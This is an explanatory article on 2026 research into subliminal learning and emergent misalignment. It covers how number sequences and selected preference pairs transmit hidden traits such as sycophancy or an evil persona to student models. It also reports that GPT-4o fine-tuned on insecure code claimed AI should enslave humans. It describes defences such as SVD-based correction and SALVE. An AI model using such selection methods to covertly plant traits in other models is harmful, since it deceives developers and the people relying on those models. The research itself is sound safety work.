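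Training on numbers does not produce the trait by itself. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained control students on numbers that the same model had written under a neutral prompt. These students' activations barely shifted in the direction associated with each trait, while the other students' activations shifted clearly.

The effect also largely disappears when the teacher and student start from different base models, so the numbers don't encode information about cats in a way that every model could learn.

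### Why the starting weights matter

A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows how an unrelated output can transmit a trait. Suppose $w$ starts at 1, and the model outputs $2w$ for numbers and $3w$ for cats. Training the teacher to favour cats raises $w$ to 1.1, which raises the cat output from 3 to 3.3 and the number output from 2 to 2.2. A student that starts at $w = 1$ and learns to reproduce the 2.2 must raise its weight to 1.1, which raises its cat output to 3.3.

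Suppose a student from another base model computes its number output as $4 - 2w$. This output also starts at 2, but the student has to lower $w$ to 0.9 to raise it to 2.2, which reduces its cat output to 2.7. Learning the same number from the same teacher therefore has opposite effects on the trait in the two students.

The argument for larger networks is similar. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, its outputs then change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight. A student with the same starting weights, trained to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, takes a first step $\Delta_S$ proportional to the sum of $J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta_T$ over the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is therefore

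$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \;\propto\; \sum_x \|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change was a small step that improved its performance on some other task, the student's step tends to improve the student's performance on that task too. If the student has different starting weights, its $J(x)$ differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a sum of squares and the overlap can be positive or negative.

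This covers only the first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the overlap lasts. It used small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten outputs. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher, but learned only to match the teacher's other three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

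The student's update and the direction that would improve digit recognition had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before.

In the experiments with numbers, a prompt gives the teacher its trait without changing any weights. Blank and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Training gave an ordinary student a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector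 removed more than half of the trait.

A steering vector for cats affects a model's answers about animals in a way we can understand, but it also slightly shifts which numbers the model chooses, because of incidental features of that model. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves the shifts in the numbers. These incidental features differ between models. When Blank and colleagues added the vectors for various traits to OLMo 3, OLMo 3 became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts.

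Hadley and Gultepe found further evidence for such accidents. They added random noise to a model's weights, then made both the teacher and the student from that noisy model. The noise strengthened the effect by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another, whereas it should have weakened the effect if meaningful associations carried the trait.

### The same numbers without the trait

The optimiser, as well as the data and the starting model, affects whether the student acquires the trait. Blank and colleagues trained some students with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and others with plain gradient descent. Both groups learned to predict the numbers about equally well, but only the students trained with Adam acquired the trait.

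Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while training all the weights produced no transfer. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This seems too strong, because with enough data and a learning rate suited to each rank, the effect appears at every rank and also when all the weights are trained.

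The prompt used in a test also affects whether a learned preference shows up. Students that Nief and colleagues trained with the ChatGPT prompt chose wolves in at most 1% of answers under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have concluded that the training had not taught the model to prefer wolves.

Subliminal learning experiments typically use tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes. Each example contributes a little, and none contains a recognisable cue. Subliminal learning is therefore not an extreme case of what happens when image classifiers learn a rare cue from one to three pictures.

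### Insecure code and harmful answers

With other datasets, a reader can see what is wrong with every example but would still be unlikely to predict the result of training on them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

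The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new requests. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They asked the fine-tuned model questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%. The researchers chose these questions to reveal the problem, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower.

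In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code in general does not explain the effect. The model also did not become broadly misaligned in a second control, where the responses contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A scan of the responses would find the same flaws in both insecure-code datasets, yet only one made the model malicious. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the examples imply, since secretly inserting a flaw is malicious but supplying a flawed example on request is not.

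They also tested a model that had not been through post-training. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task for a web application. Training on insecure code again produced misaligned answers, and training on secure code produced far fewer. The association between insecure code and other kinds of harm therefore does not depend on post-training. But the exact rates are uncertain because it can be hard to tell a malicious answer from insecure code when the answer is code.

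Betley and colleagues built a second dataset in a way that resembles the experiments on subliminal learning. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and trained a new copy on the results. This copy gave misaligned answers, particularly when the format of a question resembled that of the training data. Training on numbers from a model with a helpful prompt, or with none, had almost no such effect. However, the sequences from the model told to be evil often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so an attentive reader might have suspected a problem.

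### Recovering a trait from the change in weights

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as a shortcut. In this account, the insecure-code dataset's creators wanted hidden flaws, so every example combines a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who conceals harm). The model cannot separate the two from the training data.

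They call such a trait spurious if the pretrained model assigns it a low probability given the task. A pretrained model assigns a low probability to malice in response to an ordinary programming request, so training has to change the weights considerably to make malice likely. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, the model already predicts that a helpful person would provide it, so training has less to change. This would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control.

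Their method for finding the trait rests on three assumptions about how the examples change the weights:

- The trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, although the strength of the push can vary.
- The task is complex, so its effect is spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of flaw that have little in common.
- Because the trait is surprising, its average push is much stronger than the task's, and strong enough to stand out from random variation between examples.

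Over thousands of training updates, the trait's effects on the weights accumulate in one direction, while the task's effects are scattered. To find the trait's direction, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix, which splits the change into components ranked by strength. Each component responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to that layer's output. Under the assumptions, the strongest component is close to the trait's direction.

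They prove that the match, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

$$1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}} - \text{an error that shrinks as the dataset grows}$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the trait's push, $m$ is that of the task's, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the trait's push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96 in a very large dataset.

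To remove the trait, they discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the pretrained one again, subtracting from every update the part along the strongest component. Whatever the pretrained model had learned about malicious people remains in its weights. The correction only prevents the model from learning a new connection between this persona and the task.

| Training data | Measure of the trait | Ordinary training | Corrected training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, corrected |
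|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial advice from Reddit | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In the first two rows, the task itself is harmful. The first row's score is the share of responses that contain insecure code, and the second row's score is how closely the model follows the style of the bad advice, so a high score in either row means that the model learned the narrow task.

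The first experiment is the most convincing. If the strongest component had mainly encoded how to write insecure code, removing it would have ruined the task score. The third is less convincing because ordinary and corrected training both made the substance of the model's financial advice considerably worse than before fine-tuning, when it scored 1.69. The share of right-leaning answers also stayed above the original 33.6%.

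Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the traits are surprising to the pretrained model, but they infer this from the results without measuring it separately. The teaching dataset would be a good test, because if the account is right, the strongest component should dominate the weight changes less when users ask for the flaws. A dominant component doesn't prove that a trait is spurious, since a simple task could also produce one. As with BEE, someone must still judge whether what the method found belongs to the task, but this method gives them a direction in the weights rather than a word for the trait.

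These experiments did not include subliminal learning, but Nief and colleagues found a similar result for it. When a LoRA adapter's rank was below 64, its strongest component alone reproduced most of the preference for an animal. However, the components' strength did not drop sharply after the first. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use such a drop as a sign that their theorem's assumptions hold, so the theorem may not explain this result.

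### Choosing ordinary examples for a hidden effect

In both kinds of experiment, whoever wrote the examples had a trait or an intention. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, instead produced hidden effects by selecting from existing data. They started with a general collection of preference pairs, of the kind used in DPO.

Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, scores each pair by how much an instruction would strengthen a model's preference for the preferred response. Let $s$ be the instruction, such as "respond in Spanish", $p$ the prompt, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

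$$\log\frac{P(r^+\mid s,p)}{P(r^-\mid s,p)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

Suppose that without the instruction, the model assigns the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one, and with the instruction, three times the probability. The score is then $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.41. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student model on them without the instruction.

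They predicted that this would work from a hypothesis about language models in general, that the log-probability of a response is approximately a product of two vectors:

$$\log P(r\mid s,p) \approx \psi(p,r)\cdot\phi(s)$$

One vector depends only on the prompt and response, and the other only on the instruction. Each has around 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Most prompt-response pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but by chance their vectors point slightly towards or away from the instruction's effect, and selection keeps those that point towards it.

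Suppose that each of 25,000 selected pairs has a component of 0.01 in the direction of the behaviour and a component of length 1 in a random other direction. Over all the pairs, the small components add up to 250, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a total length of about 158. Training therefore moves the model mainly towards the behaviour, even though the behaviour would be almost undetectable in any single pair.

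The experiments confirmed the prediction for several behaviours, including preferring an animal, adopting the persona of an evil ruler, and answering in Spanish or another language. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the researchers removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. For the language experiments, they kept only English text.

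In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied the method to 740,000 preference pairs from Tülu 2.5, an earlier dataset in the Tülu series. They used a small OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another 25,000 for misalignment. Training on either set increased the intended trait compared with both the original model and a model trained on randomly chosen pairs.

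Unlike most number sequences, the selected pairs also affected models from other families. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute this to different models representing prompts and responses in similar ways. Models may represent ordinary text more similarly than lists of numbers because they have all learned much the same things about the many subjects it covers. How much an effect depends on the base model therefore varies with the data.

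### Whether these traits are spurious correlations

A correlation requires two things that vary. In the insecure-code dataset, the malicious persona is present in every example, so nothing in the dataset can correlate with it, and we cannot calculate an odds ratio. The association appears only when we compare the dataset with what the model learned in pretraining, where most people who answer programming questions are not malicious. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' definition accounts for this because it makes "spurious" depend on the model's expectations.

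With this extension, the name suits emergent misalignment fairly well. The rules "put flaws into code" and "be malicious in general" both fit all 6,000 examples, just as shape and background both fit the pictures when every cow stands on grass. Counterexamples help here too. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless examples became broadly misaligned only if at least 75% of the data was insecure.

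The term "spurious correlation" fits the number sequences less well. No property of a sequence is correlated with cats the way grass is correlated with cows, except through the particular weights of one model. The closest parallel among image classifiers is feature contamination, in which the network learns backgrounds that do not predict the label either. Pairs chosen by Logit-Linear Selection do correlate measurably with a behaviour, but the correlation depends on a model's probabilities as well as on the text.

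### Searching the data with the base model's help

If a trait is invisible in the examples but depends on the base model, a search that uses both might find it. Hu and colleagues showed why this should work when a system prompt gave the teacher its trait. Let $s^*$ be that prompt. If we give the original model some other prompt $s$ and measure how badly it predicts the teacher's answers, the average loss is

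$$\text{constant} + \text{average over } x \text{ of } D\big(P(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

where $x$ is a request for numbers and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $D$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can predict the data better on average than the one that produced them. To find the trait, one can therefore search for the prompt with the lowest loss.

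There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first searches for a list of 128 vectors that works well in place of the prompt's words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text. Because the answers are unreliable, SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

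They tested SALVE on number sequences generated by teachers with prompts about cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt recovered for cats began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". On average, the recovered prompts improved prediction about three quarters as much as the true prompts did. Seven other methods of searching for a prompt's words never named the animal.

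SALVE also worked on most of the selected preference pairs. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could infer the trait. This almost never happened with randomly chosen pairs, so the method doesn't seem to find traits in arbitrary data. However, some of the recovered text was invented, such as the remarks about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattering the user.

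Inspecting the data can reveal a hidden trait if the inspection includes the base model, at least for datasets that researchers built to contain such a trait. Hu and colleagues did not test this approach on data with unknown effects. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and fine-tuning can change a model in more ways than a prompt can.

A student may not acquire a trait even when that trait can be correctly recovered from the training data. SALVE found the right animal in numbers from two Llama 3 models, but ordinary training on those numbers hardly changed the students' preferences. Hu and colleagues then added 16 arbitrary tokens (words, word fragments or emojis) to the students' system prompt during both training and testing. The students began to acquire the trait, even though the numbers and starting weights were the same as before.
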